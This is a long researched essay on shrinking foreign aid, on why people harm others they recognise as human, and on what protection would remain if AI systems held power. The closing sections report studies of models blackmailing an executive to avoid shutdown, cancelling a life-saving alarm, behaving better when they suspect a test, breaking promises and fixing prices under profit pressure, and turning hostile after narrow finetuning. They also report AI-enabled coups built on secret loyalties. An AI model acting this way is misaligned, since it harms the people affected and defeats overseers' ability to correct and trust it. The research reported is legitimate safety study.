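The main donor countries gave 0.34% of their combined national income as aid in 2024 and 0.26%, or $174.3 billion, in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects these figures. For a household with an income of $50,000, those shares would be $170 and $130 a year. The 2025 total overstates what went abroad, because 13% of it paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations' target of 0.7%.

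Official development assistance fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest fall ever recorded. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that 26 of 34 donors reduced their aid. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. According to the German broadcaster DW, it now gives less relative to the size of its economy than any of the other donors. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%.

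The donors' economies grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the OECD, but many governments had budget problems and some wanted money for defence. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for its armed forces. EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026) puts world military spending at a record $2.9 trillion, about seventeen times the donors' aid, although that total includes countries that give little aid.

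The 2025 figures are preliminary, with final ones due in December 2026. The 2026 figures are projections from the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term*, published in June 2026. The table shows changes in net aid. Total aid fell slightly more in 2025 by this measure than by the OECD's main one.

| Recipients | 2025 (preliminary count) | 2026 (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −23.3% | −6.9% |
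| Sub-Saharan Africa, direct aid from donor countries | −26.3% | −11.6% |
| Least developed countries, direct aid from donor countries | −25.8% | −10.9% |

The OECD also expects money for health to fall to as much as 63% below its 2022 peak. Its projections have been too optimistic before. According to Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*, its middle forecast of June 2025 was $19 billion above what donors gave that year. In November 2026, *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still used the projected fall of 6.9%.

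In contrast, although the United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91%, 23 other donors increased theirs. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions. All of sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than thirty times as many people, received $29.2 billion. Nearly half of Ukraine's total came through a special loan scheme, so the comparison exaggerates the donors' generosity, but even without those loans, aid per head was far higher in Ukraine. Many Europeans see Ukrainians as people like themselves, but they also fear Russia, and we can't tell from the figures which mattered more.

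The number of people the cuts will kill is uncertain. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that ending most American aid programmes would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five. They estimated how mortality had varied with American aid in the past, then assumed that the money would disappear and nobody would replace it. The projection will be too high if other donors or the recipients' own governments fill part of the gap, or if the countries that received more aid were improving for other reasons.

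A count of actual deaths will take much longer. Many poor countries don't register most deaths and rely on household surveys to measure child mortality. The largest programme of such surveys lost its American funding in early 2025. Carsten Staur, who chairs the OECD's donor committee, told reporters that the cuts had direct and potentially deadly consequences where people had no alternative to aid, El País reports, but he gave no number of deaths. Even with good records, nobody will be able to say which children would have lived without the cuts.

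Not every public has supported the cuts to aid. Watson's *Auch die Schweiz reduziert ihren Beitrag zur Entwicklungshilfe* cites a survey by the university ETH Zurich in which three-quarters of Swiss people opposed further reductions. Swiss aid still fell from 0.49% to 0.46% of national income. In Britain, polls found that more people supported than opposed moving money from aid to defence. Anneliese Dodds, the minister for international development, resigned over the decision, as Twisleton had over Irish relief in 1849, but the government went ahead.

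Americans' views on foreign aid depend partly on a mistake about its cost. In February 2025 the health research organisation KFF found that Americans thought, on average, that aid took 26% of the federal budget. The true figure was about 1%. The share who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they heard the true figure.

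## Does recognising people as human stop those who harm them?

Voters who let an aid budget shrink never meet the people who lose the money, but soldiers, overseers and bailiffs do meet the people they hurt. Many writers have concluded that nobody could do such things at close range without first ceasing to see the victims as people. If they are right, shared humanity is a strong protection, because persecutors have to stop recognising it before they can begin. The alternative is that persecutors can harm people while fully recognising them as human.

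### Seeing victims as less than human

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, argues that people, like other social animals, have inhibitions against killing their own kind. Societies have found ways to switch these inhibitions off, including intoxicants, ritual, long-range weapons and the belief that the victims are subhuman. In his account, killers still recognise the victim as human on sight, but they also believe the supposed experts who tell them otherwise. Holding both beliefs at once makes the victim seem monstrous to them, as a werewolf is more horrifying than a wolf.

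His best evidence is what perpetrators have said. Elie Ngarambe, who took part in the Rwandan genocide, told an interviewer that he and others had not known the Tutsi were human beings. Werner Catel, a professor of medicine involved in the Nazi programme that killed disabled children, insisted in a 1964 interview that such children would never become human. Perpetrators have a motive to excuse themselves, but Catel was still recommending the killings nearly twenty years after the war.

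Psychologists usually study milder attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), Nick Haslam and his colleagues distinguish seeing people as like animals, without reason or refinement, from seeing them as like machines, without warmth or emotional depth. Nour Kteily and his colleagues showed people a picture of an ape evolving by stages into a modern human and asked them to place groups on it from 0 to 100. In one American sample from 2015, the average rating was about 92 for Americans and about 78 for Muslims.

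Someone who gives Muslims a low score may only mean to insult them. Smith knows of a single study, by Landry and colleagues in 2025, that asked people whether they meant such descriptions literally, and a significant proportion said they did.

### Why take revenge on something that isn't human?

The philosopher Kate Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, accepts that recognising someone as human tends to make us kinder, other things being equal. But she points out that only a human can be a rival, a traitor or a servant who has forgotten her place. The abilities that make a person a possible friend also make her a possible threat, and the wish to defeat or punish her can outweigh sympathy.

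Manne's main example is Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 after announcing that he would punish women for preferring other men. He plainly believed that these women had minds, made choices and could love someone, and he hated them for not choosing him, so telling him that women were people would have been useless.

The psychologists Paul Bloom and Harriet Over make similar arguments about mass persecution. The Nazis humiliated Jews and claimed to be punishing them for crimes, and American lynch mobs said they were bringing the guilty to justice. Humiliation and punishment make sense only if the victim is seen as human. Over and Florence Enock also question how psychologists measure dehumanisation. In their experiments, people attributed pleasant traits to their own group and unpleasant ones to outsiders, whether or not the traits were distinctively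 human, so some apparent dehumanisation may be ordinary dislike.

Smith replies that people can sincerely believe contradictory things. A woman who took part in a 1993 pogrom against Roma in Romania told a reporter that the Roma were both criminals and vermin. Only humans can be criminals, so a sceptic would treat "vermin" as an insult, but Smith thinks she meant both. Behaviour probably cannot settle this, because both interpretations fit a persecutor who alternately treats his victims as humans and as animals.

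Both sides agree that people can recognise their victims as human and still treat them with extreme cruelty, and this matters more for vulnerable groups than the disagreement does. Even Smith holds that dehumanisers never completely lose sight of their victims' humanity. But if he is right, persecutors usually need propaganda or some other help to overcome that recognition, and their opponents can try to counter those influences.

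*Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, gives each side some support. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists wrote less and less about Jews as people with feelings, which fits the idea that dehumanisation weakens concern. Once the mass killing had begun, they wrote more about Jews as planners and schemers, which seems to portray them as human enemies.

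### Harming for money and harming as punishment

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) suggests that the answer depends on why people do harm. Someone who hurts others for gain would rather not think about their pain, so it helps him to imagine that they feel little, but someone who thinks his victims deserve to suffer needs them to feel pain and understand why.

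In one of their five experiments, 363 Americans imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some would receive $2 million for doing it. Others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. In each group, half the participants read only that he was a man. The rest read that he was called John, was 29, and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Everyone then rated their willingness from 1 to 7.

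| Reason for breaking the thumb | Described only as "a man" | Described as John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Punishment | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description made people less willing to hurt him for money but had no clear effect on their willingness to punish him. Similarly, in a survey about American drone strikes, people who thought Iraqi civilians had less capacity to think and feel were more willing to accept strikes that killed them. Beliefs about terrorists' minds had no such connection with support for killing them.

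Another experiment tested whether harming someone can also change how people see him. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated his capacity to think and feel at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who imagined no harm. People who imagined pricking a cruel man as a punishment did not lower their rating of him. If harming people for money has the same effect outside experiments, an employer or landlord who profits from hurting people may come to see them as less able to think and feel.

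These results need some caution. The participants were internet users paid 25 cents to answer hypothetical questions. In the thumb experiment, the evidence that the description mattered more for money than for punishment fell short of the usual statistical standard. Calling someone "a man" makes him anonymous but does not deny that he is human, so the experiment resembles the charity studies of named victims, many of which have not held up. However, FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists a successful replication by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024.

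By contrast, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found in three studies that the angrier people were with a criminal, the less human they considered him. But their measure of dehumanization included traits such as coldness and lack of refinement, whereas Rai and colleagues counted only the denial of thoughts and feelings. An angry person may well think a murderer is cold without doubting that he feels pain.

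### Which kind of harm did displaced groups suffer?

Most of the harm to displaced groups was done for gain. The owners of the Sutherland estate wanted rent from sheep farming, and Leopold's agents in the Congo wanted rubber. According to Rai and colleagues, recognising victims' humanity should restrain people most when they harm others for gain. Antislavery campaigners tried to encourage this recognition with their medallions.

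Some of those who profited from harming others denied that their victims were human. Defenders of slavery told the English clergyman Morgan Godwyn, who published their claims in 1680, that Africans resembled men but were "indeed no Men". Godwyn answered that slave owners put slaves in charge of other slaves, which nobody would do with cattle. But many members of elites harmed people without denying their humanity. Governor Arthur admired the Aboriginal Tasmanians while he was removing them from their land.

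The treatment of paupers in England and Ireland was closer to punishment. The reformers of 1834 and many British critics of famine relief thought the poor had chosen idleness and could choose otherwise, so they credited the poor with reason and free will. Reminding these critics that paupers were human would not have changed their minds, because they blamed paupers as human beings. The vigilantes who murdered ranch workers in California wanted revenge as well as land.

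### The policemen at Józefów

Rulers who gave such orders needed other people to carry them out. The historian Christopher Browning studied one such group, Reserve Police Battalion 101, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), relying mainly on interrogations that West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, many of them dockers, drivers and other workers.

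On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them to send Jewish men of working age to a labour camp and to shoot the women, the children and the old. The Jewish men sent to the camp would live a little longer because the Germans wanted their labour. Trapp then said that any of the older men under his command who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did.

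The battalion shot around 1,500 people that day. Many of the killers were splattered with blood, and some found they couldn't go on. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of it once the killing had started, by asking for other duties or hiding. None of them was seriously punished. Browning adds that, in decades of trials, no defendant could document a case of a German facing dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

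Few of the men who stopped gave moral reasons. Most spoke of physical revulsion, and some told their comrades they were "too weak", which allowed the others to think of themselves as strong. One man asked a mother and daughter he was due to shoot where they came from. They were Germans from Kassel, and he decided to take no further part, perhaps because they were his compatriots. A lieutenant who refused in advance explained that he did not need a career in the police. He owned a business in Hamburg, which made it easier for him to refuse.

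Browning attributes much of the killing to conformity, since a man who refused to shoot left the horrible work to his friends and risked their contempt. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), read many of the same interrogations and concluded that the men killed because they thought Jews deserved to die. The records can't fully settle this, because suspects had reason to hide any hatred of Jews, which could make a murder conviction more likely. If Goldhagen is right, the policemen saw the shootings as punishment, and we wouldn't expect recognition of the victims' humanity to stop them.

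Still, the men's revulsion was real enough for commanders to plan around it, which changed how the victims were killed but did not save them. In later massacres, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, while the battalion cleared the ghettos and loaded people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Smith suggests that Himmler adopted gas chambers partly because they reduced face-to-face killing. By the end, the battalion had helped to kill at least 83,000 people.

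### General Xu Qinxian

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded China's 38th Group Army in May 1989, when protesters filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing and the country's leaders decided to impose martial law. On 18 May his superiors summoned him from hospital and ordered him to send 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. He asked what the order meant by "other weapons", and when they told him heavy machine guns, he refused to lead the troops.

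People had long heard about Xu Qinxian's refusal, but his own explanation became public only in November 2025, when six hours of video from his secret trial leaked. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the footage to 17 March 1990. In the transcript, which Human Rights in China published as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says that a mass political movement should be dealt with mainly by political means, and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. He had told his superiors that this was unlike a battle because good and bad people, soldiers and civilians, would be mixed together. He had feared "a large-scale bloody conflict".

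He also admitted having said that whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history". So he was concerned about his reputation as well as the civilians, and we can't tell from the transcript which mattered more. As a defendant before a military court, he also had reason to present himself as a loyal officer with practical doubts. But selfishness doesn't explain his choice, since he lost his command and reportedly spent years in prison. Human Rights Watch reports that he was sentenced to five years and died in 2021.

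Xu's refusal did not stop the army. Under pressure, he telephoned the order to his political commissar but said he could not command the operation himself. At his trial, he stressed that he had not obstructed his troops. They marched without him and were among the units that shot their way into Beijing on the night of 3 June. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. Like Twisleton, who resigned over Irish relief, Xu kept himself out of a policy that other officials were willing to carry out.

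### When do soldiers change sides?

Refusal achieves more when many people refuse together. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They report that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They estimate that the largest nonviolent campaigns had roughly a 60% chance of getting soldiers or police to defect, far more than the smallest ones. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces were considerably more likely to succeed.

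Some of this effect is probably reverse causation, because officers also desert governments that are about to fall. They do this to protect their own future, though the crowd also benefits. In Egypt in 2011, the generals who let President Mubarak fall had large business interests to protect.

Soldiers are also more likely to hold back when they share an identity with the protesters, and a large crowd is likely to include people they know. Chenoweth describes a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to fire on demonstrators in 2000 because he thought his children might be among them. In Bahrain in 2011, by contrast, the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni, with many recruits from abroad, while most protesters were Shia. The forces stayed loyal and crushed the protests. In Syria, many of the soldiers who deserted were Sunni conscripts, while officers from President Assad's own Alawite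 minority mostly stayed. These cases suggest that a ruler who expects to use force against his people has good reason to recruit soldiers from outside the groups he fears.

### Refusing to fire on strangers

Soldiers have occasionally protected people who were unlike them. In April 1930 two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against protesters in Peshawar, British India. The soldiers were Hindus from the Himalayas, and the protesters were mostly Muslim Pashtuns who spoke a different language. A court martial sentenced one of the leaders, Chandra Singh, to life imprisonment. The nationalist movement had given the two groups a common cause against the British, so this is only partly a case of helping strangers.

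Captain Silas Soule shared no such cause with the Cheyenne and Arapaho camped at Sand Creek, Colorado, in November 1864. When Colonel John Chivington's troops attacked the camp, Soule and Lieutenant Joseph Cramer kept their companies from firing. The other troops killed more than 200 people, most of them women, children and the elderly. Soule testified against Chivington, and a soldier shot him dead in Denver a few months later.

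On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American infantry killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of people hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they started shooting the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the group to safety, and his furious report by radio and in person helped end the killing. By then the soldiers had killed about 350 to 500 people. Thompson did not share the villagers' language, religion or nationality, and he risked his life and career for them, so sympathy or a sense of duty toward them as human beings is by far the best explanation for what he did.

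But Soule and Thompson were exceptional, and a few exceptional people can do little to protect a small group of victims. If a fifth of a 500-man battalion refuses to shoot 1,500 villagers, the other 400 can still do it by killing about four people each. A government trying to hold a capital against half a million protesters is much more vulnerable to refusals, because it needs most of its units to obey and one open refusal may encourage others. A displaced group is seldom large enough for its attackers to need that much obedience, and it often lives far from where the soldiers' families would see what they did.

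## What protection would be lost if AI systems held the power?

Refusals like Hugh Thompson's at My Lai were rare, but every ruler has needed people to carry out his orders. AI systems could remove that need along with the need for workers. Whether people would then have any protection left depends on who gives the orders, and discussions of AI often confuse three situations:

- A few human owners rule through AI workers, officials and soldiers. The owners may still feel sympathy, but they no longer depend on the population, and no human subordinate can refuse an order.
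- AI systems hold power and don't care about people. Dependence and sympathy are both gone, so only law or bargaining could help.
- AI systems hold power, and their developers have trained them toward humane values. Those values would have to do the work that sympathy did, without any dependence to support them.

### What oil states do for people they don't need

Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources, are the closest we have to a test of rule by human owners. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large literature claiming that oil makes countries more prone to autocracy, bad administration, violence and slow growth. They doubt much of it and attribute the apparent pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

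Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state gains by building schools if it taxes wages, but not if it taxes a few AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would see a shift toward such revenue as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers.

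But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenue of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez also use the rentier-state comparison in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), but they write that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

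Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity mainly by fear. When Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, he faced a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and used welfare to win people over. They found a similar pattern in other oil-rich countries where rebels threatened the central government. This makes Oman a poor model for a future in which rulers have AI soldiers, because those rulers would have much less reason to fear a rebellion.

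Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and static version of Norway. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its government still needs its citizens' votes and work. Its history suggests that new wealth need not destroy institutions that people built while they were needed, but it can't show how long such institutions would last if the government needed nobody.

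### An army that doesn't refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a small group seize control of a country without persuading many others to help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable ones.

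Human sympathy would still exist in such a country, but it would matter much less whether most people had it. An unfeeling ratepayer in an English parish was one of many people with a say. If one man commands the whole army and economy, the treatment of powerless people depends on his feelings, and someone who has just staged a coup is unlikely to be more compassionate than most.

A leader who seized power with AI might not keep it for long. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup while removing the people who could have kept those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would be an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

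### Would a basic income last?

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would introduce or keep a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that is usually proposed as the answer to mass unemployment. They think economic growth fast enough to pay for it may come only with general-purpose robots, after many office workers have lost their jobs. A country that taxed its AI companies to support idle citizens might also fall behind one that didn't. Without a basic income, people who lost their jobs would live on charity at best.

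David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave another reason for pessimism in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. When people create their own wealth, he argued, one person's success need not hurt another. If everyone lives on a fixed payment from the state, more for one group means less for the rest, so each group would have reason to argue that others deserved less. He compared the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. He also thought the government would feel forced to restrict protest if 30 or 40% of the population had nothing to do except protest.

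Tom Davidson, one of the researchers on coups, is more hopeful in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages vanish, the profits of an AI economy will go to its owners, who by default will be human. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income. People would then receive money every year without another vote.

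Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so Davidson's plan makes people rely on the state even more. Davidson answered that people already rely on it completely. They do, but the state now relies on them too, and under his plan it would not. Irwin and colleagues therefore want to tax AI use early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

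Supporting everyone could become very cheap. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take 1% of output. That is about four times the share of national income that the main donor countries gave as aid in 2025. In an economy a thousand times larger, it would take 0.1%. English parishes raised widows' pensions when they had little to gain from it, so Drago and Laine seem too pessimistic if they think no elite would pay even such a small share.

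Duvenaud argues that people will eventually need something the machines also have a use for, such as land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose a family's income grows by 2% a year, the rent on its land grows by 5%, and rent starts at a tenth of its income. After fifty years, rent takes over two-fifths of the family's income. After eighty, it takes everything, although that income is nearly five times as high as at the start. For the family to stay, someone would have to keep the land from going to a better-paying use, much as a Highland landlord gave up money every year he kept his tenants instead of letting the land for sheep.

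### Would human owners stay in charge?

Duvenaud thinks the owners themselves could lose control. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections when industry began, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings kept their titles but became figureheads. People who owned a vast machine economy but neither ran nor understood it might be in a similar position. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%, though he admitted he had no decisive argument that people would be left without even a small income.

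Davidson finds this unconvincing if the AI systems are aligned, meaning they do what their owners want. The heads of a few governments and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and agree to change course if so. He thinks complete human disempowerment with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to have time to respond, since the process would be gradual.

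Kulveit replied that large institutions do not simply obey whoever is nominally in charge. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. Ministers could have just as little say over AI systems that served the government as an institution. A reader objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. That is a good objection to the analogy, though monarchs later gave up some powers more peacefully.

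This dispute matters less than it seems to for everyone outside the elite, because most people lose their usefulness to the powerful whichever side is right. The difference is whether they then depend on the sympathy of a few humans or on whatever AI systems have instead of sympathy.

### Could law protect people from AI systems that don't care?

Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about what AI systems value and more about whether they obey the law. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people he liked and protection from theft, rather than study the residents' answers to a survey about values. Once AI systems far surpassed people, humanity would be in much the same position, living on its property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that humans and powerful strangers should live among each other and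 keep the peace through the same institutions, so that alliances would form across the two groups.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether law would still work without empathy. Laws survive partly because anyone who plots to rob a minority risks punishment until most of the powerful have joined the plot. People also fear that if one group is robbed, they may be next. Both reasons could restrain selfish AI systems. But laws may also survive because most people would rather not rob the helpless, and AI systems may not share this reluctance. The essay suggests looking at how societies treat groups most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as hated minorities, and guesses that law helps even them.

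Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AI systems should own property too, so that they have a stake in keeping property secure. He gives the example of Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states have enough votes to amend the constitution and divide up that property, but he says they don't because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next.

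His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could keep property rights for everyone who produced something and take what idle humans owned. Assadi replied that each generation of AI would expect a newer one to make it obsolete, so none would want a rule that allowed others to rob the unproductive. This argument holds only if AI keeps improving and older systems can't upgrade themselves indefinitely. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well, but Filan thought AI systems would be much easier to modify than brains.

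Colonial history counts against this argument. Settlers in Tasmania and California took the inhabitants' land while respecting one another's property. Few seem to have worried that they would be next, because the racial boundary made it clear who was safe. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about this kind of boundary, because it lets the powerful agree on a victim without threatening each other. The essay recommends a wide variety of AI systems and human-machine mixtures, so that there is no obvious place to draw the line. Separate laws for humans and AI would be dangerous because they would create such a boundary.

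Law protected some people who had little else to rely on. An English pauper had a legal right to relief from his parish, which an Irish pauper lacked, and this probably saved many lives. But Parliament changed the English law in 1834, once the people who controlled Parliament wanted to pay less. Laws could protect humans from AI systems for as long as enough of those systems had reason to keep those laws.

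### What our treatment of animals suggests

People already hold almost complete power over other species. Hanson says we claim to care about wild animals but don't much like them, because they can't obey laws or become useful partners. We drive them off land mostly because we want it for something else, which doesn't require hating them. Duvenaud fears something similar for people.

Being useful has not protected farm animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and keep many of them in cramped conditions because it is cheaper. Like enslaved workers, these animals can't leave, so our need for them is a reason to breed and confine them. Horses are closer to displaced workers. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. Numbers later recovered somewhat because people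 enjoyed riding, but people kept far fewer horses out of affection than they had kept for work.

Still, people feel sympathy for other species. The abolitionists Buxton and Wilberforce helped found the first society against cruelty to animals in 1824. In 2018 Californians voted by a large majority to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, though the ban was likely to raise their food bills. But Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming in 2022. Restraint evidently doesn't require shared humanity, though restraint toward animals has usually been weak when it was expensive.

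The comparison with animals is inexact in several ways. AI systems would not need to eat us. People can argue, make contracts and go to court, which no animal can do, although Aboriginal Tasmanians could also argue and negotiate and still lost their land. The most important difference is that animals had no influence over what humans came to care about, whereas AI developers train their systems on human writing and can try to choose their values, at least for now.

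### Could trained values be steadier than sympathy?

Davidson describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that were truly aligned. A stronger argument is that human sympathy weakens when victims are distant, unfamiliar or numerous. An AI official need not have these limits. It could read the millionth request for famine relief as carefully as the first. It would not profit from evicting people to make room for a sheep farm, and it would not need a photograph to believe a report of starvation. India's Famine Codes also gave help without relying on an official's pity, but an AI system could notice when the relief wage was too low and raise it.

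If we could build an AI that wanted what is good for people, it would protect them better than law, because it would help them even when they had nothing to sell. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* answers Hanson by comparing what we gain from trading with the world economy to what we would gain if that economy wanted above all to please us.

Developers have published the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and those its actions affect. It notes that past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate one, even if Anthropic gives the order, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on a chain of command, in which the model gives priority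 to instructions from OpenAI, then businesses, then users, within fixed limits.

Neither company claims to be designing a ruler, and Anthropic currently wants Claude to give human oversight priority over its other values. Anthropic also admits that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as the document describes. These documents are evidence of what the developers intend, but we have to look at the models' behaviour to learn how far they have succeeded.

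### Do models value lives equally?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and inferred the values that best explained the answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

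People usually care less about those who are far away, and this is almost the reverse bias. An American company had built a model that seemed to put less value on American lives, though probably nobody intended it.

GPT-4o also seemed to give the number of lives less weight than it should. The value it appeared to put on lives rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 lives saved to 100 counted for about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step saves ten times as many additional people. The model still preferred to save more people, but the curve looks rather like human insensitivity to scale. The model may have learned this from human writing, or the study's method may have produced it.

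These results are less solid than they sound. The questions forced the model to choose between lives, with no option to rate them equally, so a slight tendency to pick one country can look like a large difference in value. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values models express change considerably with the format of the question. A model whose answers change when a question is reworded may have no stable values about whose life matters more, which would itself be a problem for anyone hoping to rely on them.

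### Do trained values hold under pressure?

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one invented scenario, an AI system managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and most of the models sometimes cancelled the alarm that could have saved him. Telling models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it.

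The researchers had designed these situations to leave few good options, and nobody was really in danger. Training has also improved since. Later in 2025, Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model almost never behaved this way in such tests, though it often remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. Good behaviour under observation is hard to distinguish from good values, in AI systems as in people.

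Ordinary commercial pressure can be enough to make an AI system act harmfully. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run a simulated vending business, told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and never paid it, and it arranged with competitors to fix prices. It may have recognised that the customers were not real. Still, it did this because it was told to pursue profit, and most of the harm that displaced groups have suffered was also done for gain.

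Trained values can also change quickly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company said that it had begun training on users' ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. That July, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts for several hours before the company stopped it.

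A landlord's sympathy might fade over years of debt, but nobody could change it in an afternoon. An AI system's values can change whenever the people able to retrain or instruct it change their intentions. Removing their control would make its values harder to corrupt, but it would also prevent people from correcting a mistake.

At Józefów each policeman decided for himself whether to keep shooting, and some stopped. If a single AI model controlled 500 armed robots, its copies would probably all obey or all refuse. A well-trained model could therefore stop a massacre that a few human refusals would not have prevented, but a flaw in its training or a secret loyalty could lead all 500 to obey.
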